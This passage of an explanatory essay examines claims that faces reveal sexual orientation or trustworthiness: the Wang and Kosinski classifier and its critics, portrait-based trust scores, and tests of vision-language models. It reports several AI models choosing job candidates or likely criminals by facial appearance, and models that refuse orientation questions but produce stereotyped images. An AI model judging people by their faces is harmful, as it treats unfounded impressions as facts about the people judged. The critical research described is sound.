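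The match with the theory is weaker evidence than it seems. Andrews and colleagues point out that Wang and Kosinski measured femininity with another neural network, which they had trained to tell women from men, and used its estimate of the probability that a face was female as the femininity score. Such a network can use eye make-up as well as the jaw, so it is doubtful that the score measures facial structure. Gender also explains little of the main result. When Wang and Kosinski tried to detect gay people with a model of gender alone, they were right 57 per cent of the time for men and 58 per cent for women.

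The theory is also too broad to distinguish between the possible explanations. Kosinski and Wang explain in *Author Note*, their answers to critics, last updated in 2022, that it predicts both faces and preferences that are unusual for a person's gender. A lesbian who wears no eyeshadow fits the theory as well as one with a large jaw. Finding the predicted pattern in photographs therefore cannot show whether the classifier relied on bone structure or make-up.

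### Eyeshadow, glasses and the height of the camera

The averaged faces differed in more than shape. The straight woman appeared to wear eyeshadow, unlike the lesbian, and traces of glasses were visible on both gay faces but on neither straight one. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell noted these details in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, a sequel to their essay on physiognomy. They surveyed 8,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, asking 77 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you wear eyeshadow?", along with questions about gender and sexual orientation.

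The answers matched the averaged faces. Straight women wore much more eyeshadow than lesbians. Gay men and women wore glasses more often and were more likely to say that they liked how they looked in them. Among women under 40, straight women wore contact lenses more often than lesbians, although both groups reported defective vision at about the same rate. The difference in glasses was therefore mostly a matter of taste.

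Wang and Kosinski had suggested hormonal explanations for two other differences, the gay men's sparser beards and the straight men's darker skin, though they allowed that fashion might explain the beards. The survey supports the fashion explanation. Straight men under 31 were 75 per cent more likely than same-sex-attracted men of that age to have a beard, moustache or goatee, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties. A shortage of hormones before birth would be unlikely to affect facial hair only in younger men. Straight men were also 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors, and the extra sun could explain their darker skin.

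Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tested how well such habits predict orientation. Their simplest rule takes one straight woman and one lesbian. If only one of them wears eyeshadow, the rule guesses that she is the straight one, and otherwise it tosses a coin. If a share *s* of straight women and a share *l* of lesbians wear eyeshadow, the rule is right with probability

s(1 − l) + ½[sl + (1 − s)(1 − l)] = ½ + ½(s − l)

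It was right 63 per cent of the time, which reflects a difference of 26 percentage points between the two groups. Six more questions, about make-up in general, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking how one looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70 per cent. The network had scored 71 per cent for women, using one photograph of each.

A real physical difference between two groups can be almost useless for telling their members apart. Height, which nobody chooses, is an example. Two per cent of the lesbians in the survey were over six feet tall, compared with 0.5 per cent of the straight women. But guessing that the taller of two women was the lesbian was right only 51 per cent of the time, because very few women in either group are that tall.

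The seven questions show that self-presentation could account for the network's score for women, but not that it did, because the survey and the photographs came from different people. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom the network did better. The result from seven questions is also well short of the 83 per cent that the network reached with five photographs of each woman, though five photographs contain far more detail than seven answers. The network's improvement with more photographs does not favour either explanation, since someone who likes glasses will wear them in most pictures and someone with a large jaw will have it in all of them.

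Make-up and glasses cannot easily explain the results of the second classifier, which used only the positions of points on the face. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed camera height as an explanation. A picture taken from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, while one taken from above does the opposite and makes the eyes look larger. The nostrils, which show more clearly from below, were darker in the averaged face of straight men than in that of gay men, and darker in the averaged face of lesbians than in that of straight women. The critics concluded that straight men tend to hold the camera low, straight women high, and gay people level. If so, the outline of the jaw would differ in the photographs even if the jaws themselves did not. However, the critics were guessing from a few averaged faces and did not measure angles in the original photographs.

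There was better evidence against the claim that VGG-Face records only fixed features. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a simple classifier on the network's output to tell happy faces from neutral ones, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. Another classifier used the same kind of output to pick out faces turned to the right, and made no mistakes on 576 test images. The output therefore contains information about expression and pose, even though the network may have been built to ignore them.

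### Signals that people mean to send

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argue in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that the main difficulty with such studies is that dating profiles are advertisements. "Gaydar", the supposed ability to recognise gay people, began as a way for members of a hidden minority to recognise one another through dress, voice, posture and place. Researchers who test it on cropped faces treat deliberate signals as bodily symptoms. The people in Wang and Kosinski's pictures had identified themselves as gay on a dating site and wanted others to know.

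The same problem affects the study's *external test*, a test on data collected independently of the training data and from a different source. Wang and Kosinski tried their classifier on about 900 Facebook pictures of white men. They report that it was about as accurate as on the dating site, whereas Gelman and colleagues say it worked less well. All these men had said on Facebook that they were looking for a male partner, and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". The test showed that the classifier had learned something that also appears outside the dating site. But the men were openly gay and had chosen their own pictures, and the set included no Facebook pictures of straight men, which the classifier might have misclassified.

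Gelman and colleagues do not reject the classification results, and they accept that face shape may be weakly related to orientation. They suggest testing the same method on other pairs of groups, such as English and French people, graduates and non-graduates, or users of two dating sites. If a classifier can separate many such pairs about equally well, its success with gay and straight people needs no special biological explanation.

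Researchers can reduce the effect of self-presentation by using pictures that the person did not choose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people guessed men's orientation from their Facebook pictures and were right about 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers used pictures that friends had posted, the figure fell to 52 per cent. They also cite a study by William Cox and others, in which human judges did no better than chance with well-controlled photographs.

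The experiments with human judges do not all agree, though. *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, a reply to Cox's study, counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people beat chance from photographs of faces or parts of faces. In one experiment that Gelman and colleagues describe, Joshua Tabak and Vivian Zayas left out anyone with glasses, make-up or facial hair, removed the hair and ears from the photographs, and converted the images to grey. Twenty-four students still identified orientation correctly 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 50. This is the best evidence in the debate that photographs contain some cue to orientation besides obvious styling. The cue could be facial structure, but it could also be expression, such as a smile or a look around the eyes, which was still visible in the pictures.

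### Two replications

Two researchers have since repeated the experiment with new photographs, and Kosinski and Wang cite both studies as successful replications. Both studies confirmed that a classifier can predict orientation from dating-profile pictures, but their further tests suggest that it does not need facial structure to do so.

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, used 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. Leuner told The Register (2019) that asking them for permission was "not feasible for a study like this". He rebuilt both of Wang and Kosinski's classifiers and added a third, which was given each face only as a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, with almost no information about the shape of the nose or jaw.

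| AUC | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Wang and Kosinski, network, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski, network, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Wang and Kosinski, distances between points, five photographs | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Leuner, network, one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, distances between points, one photograph | 0.62 | 0.72 |
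| Leuner, 25 coloured squares, one photograph | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The 25 squares predicted orientation as accurately as the distances between points on the face did. A single square with the average colour of the whole picture did barely better than chance. Leuner found that straight women and gay men had brighter pictures. He listed possible causes, including make-up, skin, professional lighting, editing, and the way different phones and websites compress their files.

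Leuner's data make the last of these causes hard to dismiss. All the straight people's pictures came from one general dating site. That site had few gay users, so he added a site for gay men and another for lesbians, which supplied about 90 per cent of the gay men's pictures and 93 per cent of the lesbians' pictures he downloaded. The network could therefore have learned to recognise the websites. Bowyer and colleagues found the same fault in the criminality studies. Wang and Kosinski used a single website, which gives their result an advantage over the replication on this point.

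Leuner also tested the rival explanations. He balanced the men's pictures so that half of each group had facial hair, and separately did the same for glasses. The network's AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67 in each case, so neither feature alone can explain the result for men. But he removed only one cue at a time, while the survey classifier had combined several weak cues.

Leuner's measurements of head angle count against part of the critics' account. If straight men hold the camera lower than gay men do, the up-and-down angle of the face should differ between them, but among the men in his sample it had a correlation of only 0.03 with orientation. Among the women the correlation was 0.10, and straight women did tend to be photographed from higher up, as the critics had supposed. The largest correlation was 0.16, for gay men tilting their heads to one side more than straight men. If the angles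 roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 would by itself give an AUC of about 0.59, so head angle could contribute to the result but would not come close to explaining it.

Leuner goes too far in concluding that head pose "is not correlated" with orientation, since all but one of the correlations he measured were statistically significant. He had also discarded every photograph in which the face was tilted up or down by more than ten degrees, so his comparison left out the most extreme camera angles. The critics' idea about camera height remains possible for women but has little support for men.

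In another test he used portraits of the critics. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed three people looking stereotypically straight and then stereotypically gay, by changing the glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle. All three of Leuner's classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label. He calculated that this had a 1 in 512 probability of happening by chance, and concluded that deliberate changes in appearance do not alter the prediction. But the classifier that saw only 25 coloured squares also passed, so the test cannot show that a classifier relies on the structure of the face. Leuner acknowledged that the two pictures in each pair had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes.

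The two studies also disagree about which parts of the face are informative. In Wang and Kosinski's study, the outline of the face predicted orientation at least as well as any other part. In Leuner's, it was among the worst predictors, and the eyes were the best. Wang and Kosinski's classifiers did better with men, while Leuner's did better with women. If prenatal hormones shaped the jaw enough to drive these predictions, we would expect the jaw to matter in both studies. The populations differed in age, ethnicity and country, and Leuner thinks the presence of some transgender women in his data may have made the women easier to classify. Even so, these conflicting results are easier to explain if each classifier learned the habits of the people on particular websites.

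Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original study, looked directly at how people present themselves in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). He reports that gay people on a dating site were more likely than straight people to wear glasses in their pictures, and that gay men uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. He then covered more and more of each image until only a thin border of background remained. A classifier could still predict orientation from the border significantly better than chance. It could also do so using only the average brightness of red, green and blue in the whole picture.

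Dawei Wang's experiment shows that at least some of the information lies outside the face, because a classifier did better than chance using only the border of the image. But it may have done only slightly better, and the border may account for just a small part of what a classifier achieves with the full picture. Kosinski and Wang had answered the objection about backgrounds with heatmaps, which colour the areas of an image that most affect the prediction. In their heatmaps, the classifier relied on the face and ignored the background. The two results are compatible, because a classifier can use the border when it has nothing else and ignore it when it has a face. But heatmaps cannot show whether the classifier is responding to a facial feature, such as an eyelid, or to the makeup on it.

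### A dispute over the released data

Wang and Kosinski published an anonymised version of their data so that others could check the results. In December 2024 the statistician Andrew Gelman posted *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, which includes a reanalysis by an anonymous psychologist and a collaborator. They questioned how Wang and Kosinski had selected the photographs. The published paper describes removing some users at random to balance the groups by age and size. The critics shuffled the full dataset five million times and applied this procedure each time. It always left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, whereas the paper reports 3,947 and 3,441.

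The critics concluded that someone must have arranged the data by hand. Gelman did not accept that this was the only explanation, though he agreed that the dataset did not seem to have been put together quite as the paper described. The critics also found that the files had changed between early 2022 and early 2023. The newer version gave the same counts every time, but those counts still differed from the published ones.

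Their most serious finding is that when they shuffled the newer data once and reran the procedure, every AUC was below 0.57, compared with the published 0.81 and 0.71. Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to the released data to protect people's identities, and had warned that results might be "minimally different". This difference is much larger, as Gelman remarked, though he had not run the code or examined the raw data himself. The shuffle could also have produced this result innocently, by separating people's labels from the numbers describing their faces. The AUC would then fall towards 0.5 however good the original data were.

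The reanalysis gives reason to doubt the exact figures in the 2018 paper until someone checks the code openly. It casts less doubt on the general finding that dating pictures predict orientation, because Leuner and Dawei Wang found the same thing using photographs they had collected themselves.

### What an AUC of 0.91 means in a crowd

Some critics objected that a classifier with 91 per cent accuracy is worse than useless. About 7 per cent of people are gay, by Kosinski and Wang's estimate, so anyone who simply called everybody straight would be right 93 per cent of the time. Kosinski and Wang reply that overall accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much smaller than the other. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, whom a classifier with an AUC of 0.91 ranks from most to least likely to be gay. The number of mistakes depends on how far down the list one goes:

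| Men flagged | Gay men among them | Share of flags that are right | Share of the 70 gay men found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% |
| Top 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% |

A hundred men picked at random would include seven gay men, while the classifier's top 100 includes 47, nearly seven times as many. Kosinski and Wang are right about this, but they concede more than they need to when they answer the objection that calling everyone straight would produce fewer mistakes. They treat the AUC of 0.91 as if it meant that 91 per cent of the labels were correct, but the AUC measures how often the classifier picks out the gay man when shown one gay man and one straight man. In a sample of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, calling everyone straight makes 70 mistakes. Flagging the classifier's top 30 makes 54, because 7 straight men are flagged and 47 gay men are missed. Flagging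 the top 100 makes 76, so the objection holds at that threshold.

Gelman and colleagues suppose instead that 4 per cent of people are gay. They calculate that even if a classifier is right about 90 per cent of gay people and 90 per cent of straight people, nearly three of every four people it flags as gay are straight. They add that neither of the studies they examined suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. The example of the 30 men contradicts this, but only by missing two thirds of the gay men. That example also assumes that 70 of the 1,000 men are gay. If 40 were, and the classifier made errors at the same rates as in the top-100 case, only about a third of the men it flagged would be gay.

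Kosinski and Wang's example also requires five photographs of each man and assumes that the classifier works as well on men in general as on men who use a dating site. Many gay men keep their orientation private. If the classifier depends on signals that openly gay men send on purpose, it will miss many of these men, and the table will overstate how well it works.

### The study as a warning

The Economist reported the study in September 2017, and within days two American gay rights organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called it "junk science". Kosinski called the criticism "knee-jerk". According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, he also predicted that algorithms would soon read intelligence, political orientation and criminal inclinations from faces. But his main defence was that he and Wang had published a warning. In *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed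 Study*, Kosinski (2017) wrote that governments and companies already used face recognition widely and knew it could identify sensitive traits, while the public, policymakers and scientists seemed unaware of the danger.

The *Author Note* points out that gay people face the death penalty in some countries and violence from neighbours or relatives in many more, and that anyone can download profile pictures that are public by default. Kosinski and Wang say that they used only free tools and standard methods, and so gave no new capability to people who might misuse it. They worried about publishing, but decided that those at risk deserved to know. They also doubt that privacy law can stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, and conclude that gay people's safety will ultimately depend on tolerance and human rights.

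They therefore argue that even if every difference between the pictures came from "grooming, lifestyle, or fashion", the threat to privacy would not necessarily be smaller, because people make many such choices without thinking and might have to change their way of life to hide them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the finding is harmless if it depends on eyeshadow. Dawei Wang's results strengthen it. He argues that because even a blurred or masked picture can reveal a person's orientation, individuals cannot protect themselves, so companies and governments should be responsible for protecting them.

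Critics have questioned whether the warning was new or helpful. Greggor Mattson, the sociologist who wrote the paper on gaydar with Gelman and Simpson, commented under Gelman's post that queer artists and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already been studying the danger. He found it patronising for outsiders to announce it to them. Leuner reports Alexander Todorov's objection that talk of reading such traits from faces could encourage repressive governments to try, even if the method does not work. In Kosinski and Wang's example, 53 of the 100 men ranked most likely to be gay were straight, so a government that acted on the list would persecute them too.

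The defence is less convincing about the study's purpose. Kosinski and Wang write in the note, "This study is not about sexual orientation or its origins". But Gelman and colleagues point out that one of the paper's stated aims was to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". The note also calls the match with prenatal hormone theory perhaps the most important reason to think that the classifier detects something real about the face. A privacy warning does not depend on that theory, since it would be just as urgent if the classifier had learned only about glasses.

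Kosinski and Wang go further and say that modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, that character is "to some extent, displayed on one's face". They suggest that character may change the face over time, that people may treat someone differently because of their face and so affect their character, or that a common cause such as hormones or upbringing may affect both. All three are possible, but the dating pictures cannot show that any of them produced the classifier's result, because a person's choice of camera angle or eyeshadow could have produced it instead.

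Kosinski and Wang's warning, which mentions surveillance cameras and government databases alongside social media, also depends on what in a photograph reveals orientation. If orientation showed in the bones of the face, a passport photograph would reveal it, and someone who had never told anyone would be in as much danger as someone with a dating profile. If it shows mainly in how people style and photograph themselves, the danger is greatest for pictures they post and much smaller for a passport photograph, which is taken under fixed lighting with a neutral expression. To find out, researchers would have to test a classifier on photographs taken under the same conditions for everyone, with no make-up or glasses. All three studies used pictures that people had chosen themselves.

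## What does a model measure when it rates a face as trustworthy?

A model that rates a face as trustworthy estimates how trustworthy the face would look to people. It learns from human opinions of faces, or from pictures and text that contain such opinions. It can therefore match people's impressions closely without learning anything about who keeps promises or repays debts. Researchers have nevertheless used such ratings to draw conclusions about the history of Europe, and general-purpose AI models will choose between job candidates by their faces if a user asks them to.

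### Five centuries of portraits

Large surveys of how much people trust strangers began only in the 1970s, so Lou Safra, Coralie Chevallier, Julie Grèzes and Nicolas Baumard used paintings to study earlier periods. They published their results in *Nature Communications* in September 2020. They reasoned that a portrait, like a selfie, shows how the sitter wants to be seen, and that people who depend on the cooperation of strangers benefit from looking trustworthy. They therefore expected faces in portraits to look more trustworthy as social trust grew.

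In *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* (2023), Guillou, Safra and Baumard explain how the scoring works. Earlier researchers had used people's ratings of faces to design artificial faces, called avatars, that look more or less trustworthy. A program called OpenFace estimated which facial muscles were contracted in each avatar, such as those used in smiling. Safra's team then trained a random forest, a method that combines the answers of many small decision trees, to predict from these muscle readings how trustworthy the avatar was meant to look. Because the avatars were based on people's ratings of faces, the algorithm learned to predict first impressions. The same two programs can score a painted face.

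According to *When painting reveals increases in social trust*, a press release from CNRS, the French national research organisation, the team scored 1,962 English portraits painted between 1506 and 2016 and found that the scores rose over time. Scores also rose across 4,106 portraits from nineteen Western European countries. Archbishop Thomas Cranmer, painted in 1545–46, got a low score, and Sir Matthew Wood, painted in 1815–16, got a high one. The rise followed income per person more closely than it followed the growth of democratic institutions. CNRS wrote of an "increase in trustworthiness in society", and Baumard told ZME Science that social trust "has increased since the end of the Medieval period".

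Reaching that conclusion from a painted smile requires several assumptions. The score has to match what viewers think of the face, the sitter or painter has to have wanted that impression, and the fashion for looking trustworthy has to reflect how much people trusted one another. To test the link between looks and trust, the team scored 2,277 selfies from six cities. Scores were higher where international surveys had found more trust and cooperation. This is relevant evidence, but if the surveys gave one figure for each place, the selfies only allow a comparison of six places.

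### The objection and the correction

Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, object that the 2020 study confused perceived trustworthiness, which is an observer's opinion of a face, with trust, which concerns how people behave. Someone may smile from discomfort or to deceive. Yet the study called its results "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust".

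Spanton and Guest also found that the data did not support some claims in the article's abstract. Safra's team had linked the rising scores to falling violence without analysing any figures on violence. The link with democracy was not significant in one collection of portraits, and in the other it disappeared once the analysis allowed for the passage of time. This adjustment matters because any two things that rise over five centuries will be correlated, even if they are unrelated.

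The scores are a weak measure even of impressions. When Safra's team compared them with human ratings of real faces, the correlation was 0.22, so the scores account for about 5 per cent (0.22 squared) of the variation in the ratings. In Quillette's *Time and Perceptions of Trustworthiness* (2020), a writer who defends the team against accusations of racism remarks that the team could have asked people to rate the portraits instead.

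Safra's reason for not doing so, which she gave in Bored Panda's *New AI Tells If A Person Is Perceived As 'Trustworthy'*, is that people who look at a sixteenth-century sitter are influenced by the clothes, the style of painting and what they know about the period. An algorithm that uses only the facial muscles avoids this. That is a good reason, and a weak measure can still reveal an average trend across thousands of pictures, but only if its errors do not change over time. Styles of painting changed a great deal between Cranmer's portrait and Wood's, and software designed for photographs may not work equally well on both.

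Spanton and Guest go further and call the algorithm physiognomy, because it turns a human bias into a system and uses it to draw conclusions about behaviour. The charge is only partly fair. Nobody used the score to decide whether Cranmer was honest, and Safra told Bored Panda that someone may "appear untrustworthy and be very nice". But her team did infer how a whole population behaved from the faces of a few members, mostly men rich enough to have their portraits painted.

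Safra, Chevallier and colleagues accepted much of the criticism two years after publication, in *Author Correction* (2022). They changed "trustworthiness" to "perceived trustworthiness" throughout, including in the title, and stated that the algorithm "does not quantify the actual trustworthiness of an individual". They deleted the claim about violence and democracy from the abstract. They added that the increase was small, that it might apply only to the elite, and that they had assumed people in the past judged faces by the same cues as people today. They attributed the weak correlation partly to the avatars' lack of hair and skin texture, both of which can affect human ratings.

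The correction kept the inference to social trust. Safra and colleagues added a sentence to the abstract calling their measure "a proxy of social trust in history". They also added an analysis using the number of book titles published per person as another sign of wealth, and presented the results as support for a link between wealth and social trust. Portraits scored higher when more titles were published, but in the European collection this link also disappeared once the analysis controlled for time. The corrected article describes the measurement accurately but still uses it to support a conclusion about social trust, which is not what it measured.

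### Monarchs and Versailles

In their follow-up study, Guillou and colleagues tested another explanation for the rise. Later collections contain more middle-class sitters, who may have cared more about looking trustworthy. The researchers therefore collected portraits of European monarchs, whose rank stayed much the same. Before looking for a trend, they checked whether the algorithm gave higher scores to women and younger people, as human raters do. The first 421 portraits failed this check, so they collected more through Wikipedia and Google, and the final set of 966 passed.

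The monarchs' scores did rise, by about 0.16 points per century when calculated from the reported figures. That is a little over a tenth of the standard deviation, the typical spread between portraits. National income no longer made a significant difference once the analysis included the date.

The same method found no rise in the portraits at the Château de Versailles. The researchers knew the sitter's age and sex for 764 of these portraits, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a trend half as steep as the one in the monarchs' portraits. Guillou and colleagues suggest this may be because few of the Versailles portraits were painted before 1600 or after 1850. They conclude that the method is "still in its infancy".

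They also mention an explanation that would undermine the original conclusion even if the rise is real. Earlier sitters may have shown they were trustworthy in other ways, such as including a dog as a symbol of loyalty, and later sitters may have relied more on their faces. The scores would then rise even if people had always cared equally about looking trustworthy.

### Choosing between two faces

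Safra's team deliberately trained an algorithm on impressions of faces, but general-purpose models learn such impressions without anyone intending it. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) compared human ratings of faces with those of CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on visible qualities such as gender, age and happiness. For most attributes, the models trained on the largest dataset gave the most human-like ratings.

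Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, tested four vision-language models in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. All but one experiment used computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had altered each face in steps to make people find it more or less competent or trustworthy. A model had to choose between two versions of the same face that were two, four or six standard deviations apart on the altered features. People find the difference hard to see at two standard deviations but obvious at six.

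The first seven experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 600 trials, it chose the version of a face that people find more competent 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Lehr and colleagues express this as an odds ratio of 7.2, meaning that the model chose the expected face about seven times as often as the other. For trustworthiness, it chose the expected face 72.7 per cent of the time, an odds ratio of 2.7. The results were similar for twelve related traits, such as "lazy", "sincere" and "aggressive".

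Two results make it unlikely that the model had simply seen these faces and their ratings in its training data. When asked about trustworthiness, it chose the expected face more often the more the two faces differed, from 53 per cent of the time for the closest pairs to 97 per cent for the most distant. Lehr and colleagues also showed it photographs of rhesus macaques that people had rated as nice or mean, and in 66 per cent of 150 trials it chose the "nice" monkey as more trustworthy.

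They then asked GPT-4o, but not the other three models, which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.7 per cent of 540 trials, an odds ratio of 2.2. It did so 91 per cent of the time when the two faces differed most in apparent trustworthiness, and no more often than chance when they differed least. The researchers had started with a longer list of questions and dropped those GPT-4o refused to answer, so the experiment cannot show how often it refuses to make such accusations.

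Another experiment was about jobs and money. Lehr and colleagues asked whom they should hire as president of a large university, whose technology startup they should invest in, and who should manage their retirement savings. They did not measure how well anyone does a job. The table shows how often each model chose the more competent-looking face:

| Model | "More competent", all pairs | "More competent", closest pairs | Hire or invest, all pairs | Hire or invest, closest pairs |
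|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

The three newer models recommended the more competent-looking candidate more often than GPT-4o did, even though they can reason step by step before answering. GPT-5's odds of recommending that candidate were nearly eleven times GPT-4o's.

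Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face in only about 63 per cent of the same trials, and suggest that the models exaggerate a human bias. They are cautious about this estimate, which they derived from people's ratings in an earlier study. They also compare one model answering many times with many people who disagree with one another. One person asked fifty times would probably be more consistent than fifty people asked once each. As the researchers acknowledge, some of the difference may therefore come from consistency rather than a stronger bias.

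The models also had no information except the faces, and were instructed to rely on their instincts if unsure. The experiments therefore do not show how much a face would matter if the model also had two full CVs. Lehr and colleagues suggest keeping photographs of faces out of AI systems that make important decisions, which would remove the risk however large it is.

The people in the pictures do not exist, so the experiments could only measure agreement with human impressions. The only justified answer was that nobody could tell from the pictures whether a person was trustworthy.

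With real faces, a model that has learned only people's impressions can be no more accurate than those impressions. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.9 with people's impressions, and the impressions have a correlation of 0.1 with how honestly the people in the photographs behave. If the model has learned nothing about honesty except through impressions, its scores will have a correlation with honesty of

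0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

A model that copied human impressions perfectly would raise this only to 0.1. A developer could spend years improving such a model and reporting better agreement with human raters without making it noticeably better at recognising honest people.

### Refusing to say, agreeing to draw

Developers train models to refuse some questions about people's appearance. Datta and colleagues, who ran the criminal-records experiment described earlier, also asked a Google model and an OpenAI model about sexual orientation. When they showed the models one computer-generated face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, both consistently refused to answer, usually replying that appearance cannot settle the question. When they showed two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, Google's model refused 92 per cent of the time and OpenAI's 91 per cent.

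The researchers then asked the models to redraw 1,002 computer-generated faces. Each request named one of four ethnic groups and asked for the person to look either gay or straight, without added people, flags or symbols. This gave eight requests per face, or 8,016 for each model. Google's model refused five. OpenAI's refused about 24 per cent, even after five tries. It refused requests containing "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and it sometimes refused a request that it accepted on another try.

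The redrawn faces differed consistently enough that classifiers trained to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones were right 83 to 88 per cent of the time. When both sets of pictures came from the same kind of request, the classifiers scored 50 to 53 per cent, about chance. Skin and hair contributed most to the classifications. Hair made up nearly half of the total contribution in female-looking faces and about a quarter in male-looking ones. Datta and colleagues connect this with the stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

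The stereotypes also carried over into text. Datta and colleagues gave the redrawn faces back to the models without mentioning the earlier request, and asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Across 28,472 sketches, the models more often gave the "gay" faces jobs in fashion and theatre, and more often linked the "straight" faces with sports such as soccer.

The models refused very few of the requests about criminal records. Classifiers told the resulting pictures apart more accurately when they came from OpenAI's model than when they came from Google's. For two versions of the request, average accuracy was 86 and 87 per cent with OpenAI's model, and 77 and 71 per cent with Google's. Presenting the request as help with a thriller made little difference.

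These results do not show that either model would apply stereotypes to a real person, since an illustrator told to make someone look gay would have to use them too. But they do show that a model's refusal to name someone's orientation is poor evidence that it has not learned the stereotype. Developers also seem to have trained models to refuse particular questions rather than all judgements from appearance. GPT-4o, for example, did say which of two faces was more likely to belong to a serial killer. Lehr and colleagues similarly argue that the safeguards focus on well-known prejudices, such as those about race and gender.

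### Personality ratings without the evidence

A model can also match human ratings without being able to identify the behaviour that would justify them. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, tested this with 27 models on 1,104 video clips, each about fifteen seconds long, of people talking to a camera. Viewers had already rated the speakers on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models rated each trait on a five-point scale, explained their ratings, and answered multiple-choice questions about the speaker's behaviour, such as when an expression changed or what a hand was doing at a given second.

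Kang and colleagues' main finding is that, on average across models, 51 per cent of correct personality ratings were unsupported by observed cues. They counted the ratings of a clip as correct if at least three of the five matched the viewers' ratings, and as unsupported if the model got more than half of the questions about behaviour wrong. The unsupported share ranged from 11 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. On average, the models got the ratings, the explanation and the behaviour questions all right for only 10 per cent of clips, and the best model did so for 33.5 per cent.

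Kang and colleagues call the 51 per cent figure a "prejudice rate", which overstates what they measured. A model could rate a woman as agreeable because she smiles, yet fail to identify the second in which the smile began. Questions about the exact position of a movement were the hardest, with an average of 31 per cent correct, compared with 65 per cent for questions about cause and effect. The models also received only a sample of frames from each video, which may have missed some brief expressions. The result does establish that a model can rate a person accurately without being able to follow what the person did.

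Even the correct ratings were only the impressions of strangers watching a short clip, and nobody compared them with the speakers' behaviour elsewhere. Researchers who train models on people's own answers to personality questionnaires avoid this particular problem.

### When impressions are worth measuring

Impressions affect people's lives whether or not they are accurate, so they are a legitimate subject of research. For his study of death-row prisoners, described earlier, John Paul Wilson needed to know how trustworthy the men looked to his volunteers, not whether they could be trusted. A model whose ratings closely matched those of such volunteers could rate many more faces, and the conclusion would still be about the courts.

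Researchers also have good reason to measure the impressions that AI models have learned. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024) presents methods for studying such biases in any vision-language model, and the experiments by Lehr and colleagues serve the same purpose. Computer-generated faces suit this work because researchers can change one feature at a time and no real person is accused of anything.

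Portraits can be evidence of how people wanted to look. Guillou and colleagues accept that someone can look trustworthy in a portrait without being trustworthy, and that portraits mainly reveal the values of the elite. They report that a change in perceived trustworthiness was much easier to detect in more than 10,000 pictures of French parliamentary representatives from 1910 to 2017. Because the people pictured held similar positions, a change in the average face is less likely to reflect a change in who was portrayed.

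A useful test is whether the conclusion would still hold if every impression were false. Juries may be harsher on men who look untrustworthy even if those men are honest. But an employer who hires someone because a model rates their face as competent is relying on the impression being true. The claim that Europeans came to trust one another more falls between these cases. It does not require any sitter to have been honest, but it does require evidence from outside the portraits that looks and trust changed together.

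The model's ratings must also agree with those of the people it stands in for, on the same kind of picture. The portrait algorithm's ratings correlated only weakly (0.22) even with those of present-day viewers of photographs. Most of the ratings it was based on came from modern Western participants, and Spanton and Guest doubt that many people in historical Europe would have judged the faces in the same way.

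Spanton and Guest also worry that someone could use a similar algorithm to make decisions about people, and that this could particularly harm ethnic minorities. In The Debrief's *No, Machine Learning Can’t Predict Trustworthiness Based on Faces*, Spanton said that nobody had sold or used the portrait algorithm commercially, but that companies had packaged similar ones before.

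## Can personality, politics or pay be read from a face?

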